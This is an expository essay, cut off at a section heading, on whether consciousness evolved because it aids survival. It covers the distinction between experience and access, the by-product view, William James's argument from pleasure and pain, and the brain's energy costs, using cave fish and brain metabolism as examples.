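# Why Consciousness Evolved: Survival Value, Energy Cost and the Will to Survive

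## What are we asking when we ask why consciousness exists?

Consciousness here means experience, such as the taste of coffee, the ache of a burnt hand or the look of a red wall. The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the usual definition in 1974, when he wrote that a creature has conscious states if there is something it is like to be that creature. Most people assume that humans are conscious and oak trees are not, and many would say that dogs, birds or even bees are conscious too. If they are even roughly right, then at some point animals without experience had descendants with it, and a biologist can ask why.

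Many people answer with a chain of reasoning that runs roughly like this:

1. Consciousness evolved.
2. It costs energy.
3. Evolution takes the path of least resistance, so a useless cost would have disappeared.
4. Therefore consciousness helps animals survive.
5. It does so by giving them the will to survive, since a creature that feels has a reason to stay alive.

This is a reconstruction of a common argument. People rarely state all five steps, and different writers rely on different ones. The questions that follow test these steps.

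The first four steps have academic versions. In *The Evolution of Consciousness*, the economists Bidner and Francois (2021) write that if inner experience takes resources to generate and aids neither survival nor reproduction, "then it shouldn't exist". *Consciousness Cannot Have Evolved*, an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, sets out the same inference in order to reject it: bile and insulin exist because they help us absorb nutrients, so if the brain produces experience, that must bring some advantage too. The third step also rests on a metaphor, since evolution has no aims and picks no paths. The literal claim is that animals which got the same result for less energy would have left more offspring, until the version that used more energy died out.

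The online essay *The motivational regress* addresses the fifth step. It argues that an animal that plans ahead needs built-in signals of better and worse that it cannot reason away and that steer its plans towards survival and reproduction. It concludes that giving a planner these signals produces something that looks exactly like experience.

The fifth step does not follow from the fourth, though. Bidner and Francois agree that the benefits of experience must have outweighed its drawbacks, but they explain those benefits without the will to live. In their view, experience helped our ancestors find good partners, because people who describe what they feel give others evidence about whether to trust them, and a rich inner life is hard for a cheat to fake.

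### Experience, access and valence

The word "consciousness" has more than one meaning, and it is easy to switch between them partway through an argument without noticing. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, the philosopher Block (1995) drew a distinction that many researchers still use. Phenomenal consciousness is experience. Access consciousness is having information in a form that a creature can use in reasoning and in rationally controlling what it does and says. Block does not require speech, because he wants to allow for access consciousness in chimpanzees.

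Block's example is a pneumatic drill running outside the window while you are deep in conversation. At noon you suddenly notice the noise and realise that it has been going on for some time. On Block's reading, you experienced the noise the whole time, but you could think about it and mention it only once you noticed it. *Access and what it is like* (1995), a commentary in the same journal, argues in reply that neither the drill nor Block's other cases show experience and access occurring separately. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025) take a middle position in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*. They hold that the distinction is conceptual, and that experience and access may turn out to be aspects of a single biological phenomenon.

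Block drew the distinction to expose a mistake that bears directly on step 4. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they guess well when an experimenter asks whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. This condition is called blindsight. A thirsty patient with blindsight will not reach for a glass of water in the blind area. (Block allows that the example, which comes from the psychologist Anthony Marcel, takes some licence, since these patients probably could not make out the shape of a glass.) The patient lacks access as well as experience, and access just is the usability of information, so the case does not establish that the function of experience is to make information usable. Block sees nothing fallacious in the hypothesis that the loss of experience causes the loss of access, but he does think it is a fallacy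 to credit experience with a job that obviously belongs to access and then treat the matter as settled.

So "consciousness" from here on means experience, unless the text says otherwise.

The argument also needs the term valence, which means the goodness or badness of a state for the creature in it. Pain, for example, has negative valence, and pleasure has positive valence. The philosopher Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, offers this definition only provisionally, because researchers disagree about whether a creature must feel valence to have it. Some hold that valence is a felt quality, so it never occurs without experience. Others, including the philosopher Peter Carruthers, hold that it is the nervous system's representation of how good or bad something is, which could guide behaviour with or without experience. Bacteria move towards some things and away from others. If such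 movements are reliable signs of valence, and valence is always felt, then bacteria feel. Anyone who doubts this conclusion has to reject one of the two assumptions.

Mikhalevich argues that proving valence is useful would not by itself prove that experience is useful. Someone would first have to show how the two are related, and no account of that relationship is generally accepted.

Two more terms turn up throughout the literature. A zombie is an imagined creature that behaves exactly as we do and has no experience. Epiphenomenalism is the view that the brain causes experience and that experience has no effects of its own. (A neighbouring thesis, conscious inessentialism, is that a creature could in principle do without experience any intelligent thing that it does with it.)

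### Four meanings of "why"

"Why does it exist?" is also ambiguous, and biologists have a standard way to clarify it. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, divided the question into four, which he labelled causation, ontogeny, evolution and survival value. *Tinbergen's four questions* (Nesse, 2018) applies them to fever as an example, and *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (Cabral-Calderin, Hechavarria and Melloni, 2025) applies them to consciousness.

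| Question | Fever | Consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism (causation) | What detects the cues for fever and adjusts body temperature? | What goes on in the nervous system when an animal has an experience? |
| Development (ontogeny) | How does that machinery form in each individual? | How does experience arise and change over one lifetime? |
| Evolutionary history (phylogeny) | How did the machinery come about over generations? | Which other species have experience? |
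| Survival value (function) | What selective advantage does the capacity for fever give? | What does experience do for an animal in its own environment? |

A neuroscientist who explains consciousness by describing activity in the cortex has answered the question about mechanism but not the one about survival value. The popular chain mixes several of the four questions. Its first step is about history, and its third and fourth are about survival value. The fifth makes a claim about how feeling works inside a living animal, which is closer to mechanism, and then uses that claim to explain a past advantage.

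The four answers are compatible, but each limits the others. In an example from Fitch and colleagues, some theories locate consciousness in the neocortex, a kind of brain tissue that only mammals have. If those theories are right, birds and octopuses have no experience, and any account of survival value has to be about early mammals or their descendants. Other theories locate a basic form of consciousness in the brainstem and basal forebrain, which have changed little across the vertebrates. If these are right, fish and frogs probably have experience too, and the advantage, if there was one, goes back to much older animals with different problems to solve. Asking what consciousness is for therefore assumes some position on which animals have it.

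### What feathers are for, and how traits arise

Fitch and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "function", using feathers as their example. A trait's selected function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it in the past. Its causal role is what it does in the organism now, whatever its history.

In a flying bird, what selection shaped the wing feathers for and what they do now are nearly the same. The long feathers are light, springy and asymmetrical, which suits them to flight, and the bird uses them to fly. The ancestors of ostriches also flew, so selection once shaped their wing feathers for flight, but ostriches don't fly, and the feathers may now serve for display or for regulating body heat. Fossils also show that dinosaurs had feathers before any of them were capable of powered flight. The function of feathers therefore depends on which feathers and which period we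 mean.

Fitch and colleagues accept either kind of function as worth studying. The distinction matters more for the popular chain, because step 3 is a claim about past selection, while experiments on living animals show causal roles in the present. Showing that feeling pain helps a rat choose a better route through a maze would be evidence, but not proof, that selection had favoured pain.

Conversely, the way red looks to us may have a selected function but very little survival value today. The philosopher Tsou, in *Origins of the Qualitative Aspects of Consciousness* (2013), points to human colour vision. Old World primates evolved three-colour vision about 30 million years ago, and one explanation is that it helped them pick out yellow, orange and red fruit. Yet colour-blind people today do about as well as anyone else at surviving and raising families.

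Traits arise in different ways. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped organisms survive or reproduce. Hearts, for example, evolved from pulsing tubes more than half a billion years ago, probably because they delivered oxygen and nutrients more efficiently.

A by-product, or spandrel, exists because it comes with some other trait that selection favoured. A contributor to the website AskPhilosophers suggests that consciousness might be like the lub-dub sound of the heart, which is useful to doctors but does nothing for the animal. Tsou gives the example of male nipples, which exist because female mammals need nipples and embryos of both sexes pass through similar early stages.

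Traits can also change function. Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, coined the word for a trait that now serves a function selection did not originally shape it for. *Sex and Death* (Sterelny and Griffiths, 1999) gives the example of the tiny bones of the mammalian ear, which were once jaw bones. Other traits become common by chance, without helping their carriers. On the Pacific atoll of Pingelap, a typhoon killed most of the population in about 1775, and one of the few survivors carried a gene variant for total colour-blindness. Today as many as one islander in ten has the condition.

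These categories overlap, which is important for step 4. Many snails have shells that coil around a central axis, leaving a hollow space called the umbilicus, and some species brood their eggs there. In *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype* (1997), Gould still classes the space as a by-product because that is how it arose. A trait can therefore be useful now even though it began as a side effect, and that might be true of consciousness.

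The psychologists Buss, Haselton and colleagues (1998), in *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels*, stress that natural selection is the only known process that produces complex functional machinery in living things, and that by-products come attached to such machinery. Someone who calls consciousness a by-product therefore still has to explain both the adaptation it accompanies and why the two go together. Mikhalevich makes the same point, and thinks that by-product accounts are if anything more demanding than adaptive ones.

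### How the brain produces experience, and what experience is good for

David Chalmers, the philosopher who named the "hard problem" of consciousness in the 1990s, asked how and why physical processes in the brain give rise to experience. Tsou treats these as separate questions. Answering the how-question would require a causal account of how neurons produce a feeling of pain or a sensation of blue. Chalmers told Tsou that this was the question he meant, and Tsou doubts that science can answer it at all. Tsou takes the why-question to be about the evolutionary reasons that particular brain states come with particular feelings, and he thinks biologists can make progress on it case by case. Pain may turn out to be an adaptation, for example, and some other feeling a side effect. Tsou admits that this does not solve Chalmers's problem as Chalmers framed it.

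The question of how the body produces consciousness can have a separate answer from the question of why consciousness evolved. A neuroscientist might one day identify exactly which activity amounts to pain and still not know whether feeling pain ever saved an animal's life. A biologist might likewise show that feeling pain did save lives without knowing how cells produce the feeling.

The late philosopher Daniel Dennett put the second question briefly. When something in the brain becomes conscious, "then what happens?" What does the animal do next that it would not have done otherwise? Fitch and colleagues propose calling this Dennett's question. They edited the November 2025 theme issue of the Royal Society journal *Philosophical Transactions B* and dedicated it to his memory.

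The editors put the issue together because, they write, philosophers and neuroscientists who study consciousness have mostly avoided asking why it evolved. In the same issue, Cabral-Calderin and colleagues use Tinbergen's terms to argue that the field has worked almost exclusively on mechanism. Bidner and Francois (2025) complain in *Why Are We Conscious* that there is still no satisfactory account of the function of consciousness, despite all the scholarly attention.

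The editors brought together 28 scholars from neuroscience, philosophy and biology and asked them for testable proposals. They reason that if consciousness has a function, researchers should be able to find out whether members of a given species can perform that function, and in what circumstances. Biologists could then compare birds, insects and fish with one another, whereas many people now judge an animal's consciousness by how much it resembles us. The editors let each contributor define consciousness, so two papers may name a function of "consciousness" and mean different things by the word.

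The issue also does not prove that consciousness has a function, since most of its contributors start from that idea. Cabral-Calderin and colleagues say they adopt it as a working hypothesis because without it the research risks losing touch with biology. That is a reasonable way to run a research programme, but it takes step 4 of the popular chain as a premise. Mikhalevich, writing in the same issue, suggests that researchers ask how consciousness evolved instead of what its adaptive function is, which leaves open the possibility that it never had such a function.

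## Does the fact that consciousness evolved show that it is useful?

Step 4 of the popular chain infers that consciousness is useful, partly from the fact that it evolved. Scientists were already arguing about that inference in the 1870s. In an 1874 lecture in Belfast, the biologist T. H. Huxley described animals, including humans, as conscious automata. Huxley accepted that animals feel, but he thought the body produces all behavior without any help from feelings. He compared feelings to the sound of an engine's steam whistle, which the engine produces but which does nothing to move it.

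Klein (2019), in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, explains why epiphenomenalism, the view that feelings have no effect on behavior, appealed to physiologists of James's time. They could already explain a reflex mechanically, as a signal that runs in from the skin and out to a muscle, and they hoped to explain voluntary action in the same way. If they succeeded, feelings would have no part in producing action.

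The American psychologist William James replied to Huxley in the essay "Are We Automata?" (1879) and again in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He called Huxley's position, now known as epiphenomenalism, the automaton theory, and complained that it made consciousness "a simple passenger in the voyage of life", unable to steer.

### James's argument from pleasure and pain

James had a general objection and a more specific one. The general one is that if consciousness has no effects, it cannot have helped any animal survive or breed, so natural selection cannot have favoured it. Klein regards this as uncontroversial, and epiphenomenalists accept it. But it does not establish step 4, because useless traits can also evolve, as male nipples did. An epiphenomenalist can therefore hold that consciousness evolved even though selection never favoured it.

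The specific objection is harder to answer because it concerns which feelings go with which events. Starvation, suffocation, burns, wounds and poison feel bad, while eating when hungry and resting when tired feel good. If feelings affect behaviour, natural selection can explain this. James wrote that an animal that enjoyed suffocating would put its head under water and die within four or five minutes. But if feelings have no effect on behaviour, a burn might give "thrills of delight" and breathing might be agony, and the animal would behave exactly as it does now.

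The philosopher William Robinson (2014), in *James's Evolutionary Argument*, lays the reasoning out roughly like this:

1. For the most part, things that benefit us feel pleasant and things that harm us feel unpleasant.
2. If pleasantness and unpleasantness have no effect on behaviour, nothing explains this fit.
3. If they do affect behaviour, natural selection explains it.
4. So the hypothesis that pleasure and pain affect behaviour is better than the hypothesis that they do not.

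James's argument is an inference to the better explanation, not a proof. He allowed exceptions, such as the pleasure of getting drunk, but thought they involved experiences that are not vital or not universal. Although he wrote about "consciousness", his argument covers only pleasure and pain, so even if it succeeds, it does not show that the look of blue or the sound of middle C was ever useful.

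In *Resolving the evolutionary paradox of consciousness*, the psychologist Zietsch (2024) gives a crude illustration of how unlikely it is that feelings would match survival value by chance. He lists thirteen situations that would have helped or harmed our ancestors, such as touching something hot, smelling something noxious, having sex or being safe and dry on a stormy night. If each were equally likely to feel pleasant, unpleasant or neutral, the chance that all the helpful ones would feel pleasant and all the harmful ones unpleasant would be 1 in 1,594,323.

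### The polar bear's coat

In 1982, the philosopher Frank Jackson gave what Klein calls the standard response. Polar bears evolved thick coats because they are warm. Thick coats are also heavy, which slows the bears down. The weight evolved because it came with the warmth, which helped the bears more than the weight hindered them. Jackson suggested that feelings may likewise be by-products of brain processes that help animals survive.

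The example of the heavy coat shows how a useless trait can evolve, but it doesn't explain why particular feelings go with particular brain states. A thick coat must be heavy because of what fur is, but nobody can yet tell from what a brain state is made of why it should come with pain rather than pleasure.

James also probably did not overlook by-products. Klein points out that James treated several mental traits, including seasickness, the love of music and the fear of heights, as what he called incidental peculiarities of the nervous system. James put the fear of heights in this group because it varies enormously from one person to another and because it harms an animal whose body is well suited to climbing.

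The pains James had in mind are different. Almost everyone, in any culture, would find breaking a limb worse than pulling out a hair, and passing a gallstone worse than having chapped lips. Klein takes these examples from Grant Allen, a writer James admired, who catalogued pains in 1877 and observed that the worse of two pains usually comes from the more dangerous bodily state. Feelings also differ in kind to suit the problem. Dehydration makes us want water, and low sodium makes us crave salt. Biologists usually take this kind of complexity and precision as a sign of selection. Klein compares it to the Australian triggerplant, which swings a column upwards when an insect lands on the flower and dabs the insect with pollen. The mechanism works only if its parts have the right lengths, weights and shapes, and only selection plausibly explains why they do.

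But complexity and precision can carry over from one thing to another. The shadow of a flying bird changes shape as intricately as the bird does, and nobody thinks selection designed the shadow. If selection shaped the brain states that register damage, and each of these states brings its own feeling, then the feelings will be as orderly as the brain states, whether or not the feelings have any effect.

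### What if laws of nature link feelings to brain states?

An epiphenomenalist can suppose that a law of nature links each kind of feeling to a kind of brain state, so that the state that registers a burn always produces pain. Selection would then have favoured animals whose brains registered burns and pulled the limb away, and the law would have ensured that those animals also felt pain.

This reply accounts for much of the order that impressed Klein. It also makes the coincidence less improbable than Zietsch's illustration suggests, because he treats the thirteen pairings as independent. If the brain marks every kind of harm with a common signal, and a single law links that signal to unpleasantness, only one pairing has to be right. But the reply doesn't explain why the signal for harm comes with unpleasantness rather than with delight or the look of green.

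James's own side can't easily answer this either. In *The Misuse and Failure of the Evolutionary Argument*, Corabi (2014) argues that people who use the argument have greatly oversimplified it. They take it to support both physicalism (the view that feelings are physical) and interactionism (the view that feelings are not physical but still affect the body). Corabi thinks this is a mistake, and that arguments of this type fail in any case.

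In his reply, William Robinson disagrees with much of this but accepts one of Corabi's central points, that natural selection can explain why burns lead to withdrawal but not why they feel unpleasant. A creature that felt delight when burned, and withdrew because of that delight, would pull its hand out of the fire as fast as you would and leave as many offspring. Physicalists have a similar problem. If pain is identical to some neural event, nothing we know about neurons explains why that event is pain and not pleasure.

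They also disagree about what the evidence is. By Robinson's account, Corabi wants the argument to start from the most specific facts available, such as the exact feeling and the exact movement that follow a particular kind of cut. Robinson replies that none of the rival views predicts facts like these. Once an injury felt bad enough to make animals avoid it, there was no further selection pressure on the exact shade of the feeling. He therefore thinks the evidence to be explained is the general fit between feelings and behavior.

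I find Robinson convincing about the evidence, but the imaginary creature still does a lot of damage.

 

Robinson himself calls James's argument formidable, because epiphenomenalists must either explain why pleasure tends to accompany what is good for us and pain what harms us, or show that their rivals cannot explain it. The example of a creature that enjoys burns lets them do the second.

Zietsch reports another answer, from Robinson's later work. Perhaps "pleasure" just means whatever feeling accompanies the brain activity that makes an animal continue or repeat what it is doing. Because of natural selection, that activity mostly accompanies useful things, so pleasure must too. This definition resolves the puzzle about the word, but Zietsch sets it aside because he is asking about how the sensations feel, and someone can accept the definition and still wonder why that brain activity feels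 good.

### Could learning explain the fit?

According to the phenomenal powers view, unpleasantness must make a creature try to avoid it, simply because of how it feels. If this is true, the creature that withdraws from delight is impossible, and James's argument works. The main support for the view is a thought experiment about Maya, a girl who has never been able to feel pain. Doctors cure her, and she steps on a nail. According to the view, she knows at once that she and everyone else will always try to avoid this sensation.

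Zietsch is not persuaded, because a nail through the foot makes us think of injury as well as pain, and nobody imagining it can unlearn a lifetime of associating the two. He also says he often bites the inside of his cheek because he likes the pain, up to the point of damaging the tissue. He sees no reason why pain could not lead to something other than avoidance if a scientist rewired the nerve pathways between pain and movement. A defender could answer that the mild cheek sensation is not really pain. Zietsch replies that if we count a sensation as pain only when people dislike it, the defender's view becomes true by definition and explains nothing.

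He proposes that each of us learns the fit during development. His account goes like this:

1. Selection gives animals inborn ways of detecting and avoiding some threats, and of detecting and approaching some rewards.
2. Certain sensations regularly accompany the detection of a threat. At first, these sensations are neither good nor bad.
3. Through repeated pairing, the animal comes to interpret such a sensation as bad, much as an animal that gets a shock whenever a red light comes on learns to avoid the light. The interpreting is not itself conscious.
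4. To interpret one's own sensation as bad is what it means for the sensation to feel unpleasant.

Pleasant sensations arise in the same way, through pairing with rewards. Colours mostly feel neutral because they accompany good and bad things about equally. Zietsch applies the idea to other features of experience. People can arrange musical notes from low to high by ear, but they can't arrange hues by wavelength without special knowledge. He suggests we learn the order of pitches partly because deep sounds tend to come from large things and partly because we control the pitch of our own voices.

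He uses a fingernail to illustrate the separation of a sensation from its interpretation. The pain of pressing one into your palm hardly bothers you, but exactly the same sensation in your eyeball, for no apparent reason, would bother you much more.

If Zietsch is right, the match between pain and harm is no evidence that selection favoured pain for its unpleasantness, because any sensation that reliably came with injury would have ended up feeling bad. Epiphenomenalists can't adopt Zietsch's account, however, because in it the animal learns about its sensations and then acts differently, so the sensations have effects.

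The account has weak points. Newborn babies cry when something hurts them, so either the learning happens very early (Zietsch cites evidence that associative learning begins before birth) or the crying comes before the unpleasantness. The account would also be difficult to test on pain itself, because an experimenter who wanted to pair pain with rewards from the start would have to cause the pain without triggering the inborn reaction to harm. The fourth step may also bring back the old puzzle. Someone who thinks that unpleasantness is itself a feeling will ask why interpreting a sensation as bad feels unpleasant rather than pleasant or like nothing at all.

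### Is consciousness too complex to be an accident?

Nichols and Grantham (2000), in *Adaptive Complexity and Phenomenal Consciousness*, try to show that consciousness is an adaptation without first identifying its function. Biologists sometimes reason this way about organs. Sharks have small capsules in the head, called the ampullae of Lorenzini, that connect to the nervous system. Biologists studied them for many years before learning that they help sharks locate prey buried in mud, but according to the biologist John Maynard Smith, nobody in that time considered that they might have no function.

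Biologists similarly took the lateral line of a fish, a row of small sense organs in channels along its side, for an adaptation before they knew that it detects currents and pressure waves. Undirected variation is unlikely to produce many coordinated parts, and a structure that takes energy to build tends to deteriorate when it stops being useful. For example, one group of hagfish that burrows in soft mud has lost its lateral line, while a related group that seems to spend less time buried sometimes still has one.

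Nichols and Grantham think that consciousness has a similar layout, with many channels feeding into one system. Their evidence comes mainly from people with brain damage, including those with blindsight. Patients with numbsense say that they can't feel anything touching their hand, yet they guess accurately about the touch. Some people with achromatopsia report seeing only in black and white but can still tell some colours apart. In each case, one kind of information enters the brain without reaching experience, while other kinds still reach it. In healthy people, information from all the channels seems to combine, so that a toothache and the sight of a couch belong to the same experience. Nichols and Grantham described this structure to several biologists, who all said that they would expect such a system to be an adaptation. Nichols and Grantham suggest that its function may be to integrate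 information from the different channels for use in reasoning and action.

In *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?* (2015), the philosophers Robinson, Maley and Piccinini object that a nonconscious system could do all of this combining, and experience could simply accompany the result. Nichols and Grantham had anticipated this sort of reply, arguing that anyone who says consciousness borrows its complexity from another system must show that the other system exists and is structurally distinct. Robinson, Maley and Piccinini answer that this is unnecessary, because if experience is a by-product of the system that combines the information, there may be no separate consciousness system.

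Stieg (2009), in *Is Phenomenal Consciousness a Complex Structure?*, uses neuropsychology to criticize the same weakness. Researchers who want to show that two mental systems are separate usually look for a double dissociation, in which one patient loses the first ability but keeps the second, and another patient shows the reverse. Nichols and Grantham offer only half of that pattern. There is also a simpler explanation of their cases. Brain damage may weaken a signal without cutting it off, and a weak signal may be enough for a good guess but not for experience. If so, the cases give us no reason to believe in a special system that the signal fails to reach.

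These objections seem strong. Biologists who studied the ampullae could see the organ's parts. Nichols and Grantham instead infer their diagram from what patients can and can't do, and the complexity in it may belong to perception rather than experience.

### Consciousness as a by-product or an accident

Robinson, Maley and Piccinini develop the alternative, which they call the by-product or accident view. On this view, complex brains evolved because they were useful, and consciousness is either a by-product of such brains or an accident that spread by chance. Either way, it has no biological function of its own.

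Their main example is the blind spot in the eye. The nerve fibres of the retina run along its inner surface and leave the eye together through a hole, where there are no cells to detect light. The blind spot exists because of how the fibres run, not because it is useful. The wiring may well be useful, though. Biologists once thought it was an unfortunate accident, but many now think it lets a special class of cells sit closer to the light, where they can control the pupil and the body's daily rhythm. So a trait with no use of its own can evolve as a by-product of a useful arrangement.

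The view that consciousness is a by-product or accident differs from epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness has no effects. By-products usually have effects, but those effects have no biological function. The human cortex is pinkish-grey, for example, and its colour affects how it reflects light, but selection never favoured the colour. Epiphenomenalists have to accept the by-product or accident view, since selection can't favour something that does nothing, but people who accept that view can still think consciousness has effects.

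That freedom is less helpful for pain than for the colour of the cortex. If pain has effects, they presumably include making animals avoid injury, and selection would almost certainly act on that. If pain has no such effects, James's question about the fit arises again. The view therefore seems more plausible for experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

Robinson, Maley and Piccinini know that "by-product" can be a convenient label for anything unexplained, so they offer three criteria for using it.

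- **The trait is not a burden overall.** Imagine a species with useful horns that happen to be bright white, which makes the animals easier for predators to see. If the horns could be another colour, selection should eventually remove the white. If they can only be white, the white will last as long as the horns are worth it. Consciousness has lasted, and there is no evidence that it does more harm than good.
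- **Nobody has both an obvious use for the trait and a plausible account of how selection produced it.** Consciousness qualifies, since every proposal remains controversial.
- **There is at least a hypothesis about what the trait is a by-product of.** In this case, it may be a law of nature that any system with enough tightly connected parts, or with enough power to process information, is conscious.

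The criteria make the label less arbitrary but do little to show that it is correct. Any adaptation whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks also passes the test of not being a burden. The ampullae of Lorenzini would have passed the test of having no known use until biologists discovered what they did. The hypothesis about tightly connected parts is the most informative of the three because it could turn out to be false, but so far it is too vague for us to tell which animals it covers.

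If consciousness spread by chance, some people might lack it, since traits that spread this way need not reach everyone, as with eye colour. Those people would survive and raise children as successfully as conscious people.

Robinson, Maley and Piccinini argue that consciousness could be a by-product even though it matters a great deal to us, because some things, such as watching movies, matter to us without mattering to evolution. They allow that consciousness may well be an adaptation, but say that we should keep the alternative open until we know more about how the brain produces experience.

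In *Consciousness, adaptation and epiphenomenalism*, Polger and Flanagan (2002) think that dreams may not be adaptations, and they find no credible account of what consciousness in general is an adaptation for. According to Robinson, Maley and Piccinini, Polger and Flanagan still conclude that, because consciousness appears so well adapted, "the null hypothesis must be that consciousness was selected for". A null hypothesis is one that researchers keep until there is evidence against it.

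This is a reasonable starting point, but it only assigns the burden of proof and is not evidence. Geneticists who compare DNA sequences often start instead by assuming that a difference spread by chance, and then look for signs of selection. Polger and Flanagan base their choice on how well adapted consciousness appears to be, which depends in large part on the fit between feeling and fitness. So anyone who accepts Zietsch's explanation of that fit has less reason to accept their starting point.

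### What evidence would settle it?

James looked at whether a trait is the same in everyone and whether its uses outweigh its disadvantages. These are sensible questions, but answering them can't show whether consciousness is useful. A by-product of the human brain would also be the same in everyone, and nobody can list the uses of experience without first separating them from the uses of the brain processes that go with it.

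Comparing species would normally help show whether a trait is useful. For example, chimpanzees have much larger testes than gorillas or orangutans. Female chimpanzees often mate with several males, so a male that produces more sperm has an advantage. Biologists found the same link between mating system and testis size in other primates, even after allowing for body size. Nichols and Grantham argue that nobody can yet make such a comparison for consciousness. There is no good test of which animals have it, and if all vertebrates do, there are no close relatives without it to compare them with.

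A reliable test for consciousness could help answer this question. If a lineage had lost experience when its way of life no longer required it, as burrowing hagfish lost the lateral line, while keeping an otherwise similar brain, that would be strong evidence that consciousness is an adaptation. Finding experience wherever brains reached a certain kind of organisation, however the animals lived, would favour the view that it is a by-product, although an adaptation that every complex animal needs would produce much the same pattern.

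During complex partial epileptic seizures, patients appear to lose consciousness but can carry on driving or playing the piano. They do only what they have practised, and seem unable to make important decisions or form new plans. This looks like evidence that experience helps with planning. Robinson, Maley and Piccinini call it tentative evidence against their own view, but point out that the seizure may disrupt experience and planning separately, or disrupt something both depend on.

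To rule this out, researchers would need cases in which experience is lost but the rest of the brain's processing is unchanged. The closest candidate that Nichols and Grantham discuss is a monkey called Helen, who had lost her visual cortex. Over several years she learned to find her way around by sight almost normally, although she still seemed unable to tell food from other objects by looking. If she had no visual experience, then an animal can steer by sight without it. Visual experience could still have a function in other monkeys, just as grasping is a function of hands even though people who lose the use of their hands can learn to grasp with their toes.

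## Does the energy cost of consciousness show that it is useful?

Male nipples show that a useless trait can evolve, but they cost a man almost nothing. A useless trait that used a lot of energy would be harder to explain, since selection should favour animals that did without it. Applied to consciousness, the argument goes:

1. Natural selection removes traits that cost energy and do nothing useful.
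2. Consciousness costs energy.
3. So consciousness does something useful.

Bidner and Francois rely on both premises. They say that experience is definitely costly to generate, and in a footnote they separate the cost of the hardware (a brain capable of experience) from the cost of running it. For the running cost, they cite measurements showing that the brain uses less glucose and oxygen when a person is unconscious. The differences are large, but they are not obviously the cost of consciousness.

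### How cave fish lost their eyes

The Mexican tetra, a small freshwater fish, illustrates the first premise well. Some populations live in rivers and have ordinary eyes, while others live in dark caves and have lost their eyes and pigment. The two forms can still interbreed, so biologists can compare a fish that has a visual system with a close relative that doesn't.

In *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015) calculated how much energy the river form of the fish uses for sight. They included both the eyes and the optic tectum, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. In a young fish weighing one gram, vision took 15% of its resting energy. A young fish in a dark cave could save this energy by doing without sight. In a fish of 8.5 grams, vision took 5%, because the eyes and brain make up a smaller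 share of a bigger body.

The same three biologists had already described another saving in *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism* (2014). River fish use more oxygen by day than by night, even when kept in constant darkness, but cave fish have lost this rhythm. When each form was kept under its natural lighting, the cave fish used 27% less energy than the river fish.

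This looks like selection cutting costs that no longer bring any benefit. But biologists still disagree about why the eyes went, as Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023), in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, explain. One alternative is chance. In the dark, a mutation that damages the eye does no harm, so it can spread by luck, a process called genetic drift. The probability that such a mutation has taken over a population after *t* generations is

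P = 1 − (4Nυ + 1)e^(−υt)

where N is the effective population size (roughly, the number of animals that breed) and υ is the mutation rate per generation. Culver and colleagues discuss a cave with an effective population of about 200 and a mutation rate of about 1 in 100,000. With those values, the probability reaches 63% after 100,000 generations. The most thorough genetic analysis puts the split between cave and river fish at 161,000 to 191,000 generations ago, which would bring the probability to about 80% or more. So drift may have had enough time to remove the eyes without any help from energy savings.

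Another possibility is that the eyes shrank as a side effect of a useful change. In cave fish embryos, a gene called *sonic hedgehog* is active over a wider area than in river fish. When researchers changed the gene's activity, the eyes, the jaws and the number of taste buds all changed. Better taste may help a fish feed in the dark, so selection could have favoured more taste buds and reduced the eyes as a result.

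The energy explanation is also incomplete. Cave fish embryos still begin to develop eyes, which then degenerate, so any energy saving probably comes from not maintaining the eyes rather than from not building them. Charles Breder, who studied these fish in their caves, doubted that they were short of food, though darkness makes food harder to find. Culver and colleagues think selection and drift probably both contributed to the loss of eyes.

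This dispute doesn't affect the first premise, since nobody denies that selection can remove a trait that uses a lot of energy and is no longer useful. But it is hard to show that this happened even with eyes, although Moran and colleagues could find the tissue that does the seeing and measure how much energy it uses. Nobody studying consciousness can do the same for consciousness.

### What a brain costs to run

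The usual evidence for the second premise is the whole brain's energy use. According to *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025), the human brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of the body's energy at rest. In early childhood, as the brain builds and reshapes its connections, it uses up to half of the body's basic energy needs. An adult's brain runs on about 17 watts, roughly the power of a dim light bulb.

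Most of this energy supports processes that continue whether or not the person is doing anything in particular. In grey matter, which contains the cell bodies of neurons and most of the connections between them, about 70% of the energy is used for signalling. The rest maintains the cells and keeps them electrically ready to fire. Jamadar and colleagues estimate that a demanding task raises the brain's glucose use only about 5% above its resting level. The neuroscientist Marcus Raichle, in *The restless brain*, calls the energy the brain uses regardless of task its "dark energy", and notes that Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their colleagues had seen more than fifty years earlier how little tasks add to the brain's energy use.

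Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka review the evidence in *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* (2025). The brain uses a fifth of the body's energy, so a task that raises the brain's energy use by 5% raises the whole body's by about 1%. Whole-body measurements also show a small effect. Reading in a chair uses the same energy as just sitting in it, or very slightly more. Professional chess players measured during a laboratory match did not use significantly more energy than when sitting and resting, despite the popular belief that they burn 6,000 calories a day during tournaments.

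Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka explain this by comparing neurons with muscles. A muscle can rest almost completely, and uses up to 70 times less oxygen at rest than in hard exercise. Neurons keep firing even when they have nothing to respond to, and some of this firing seems to protect them by preventing toxic by-products from building up. When someone stops doing a crossword, the brain systems involved don't switch off, and other systems become busier as the person's mind wanders.

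Neither the 5% figure nor the 20% figure measures how much energy consciousness uses, though the first is sometimes taken to show that it uses little and the second that it uses a lot. A person resting in a scanner is as conscious as a person doing sums, so the 5% is the energy used to change from one conscious activity to another. The 20% covers everything the brain does, including keeping the heart beating and the hormones in balance.

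### Brain energy in sleep, anaesthesia and coma

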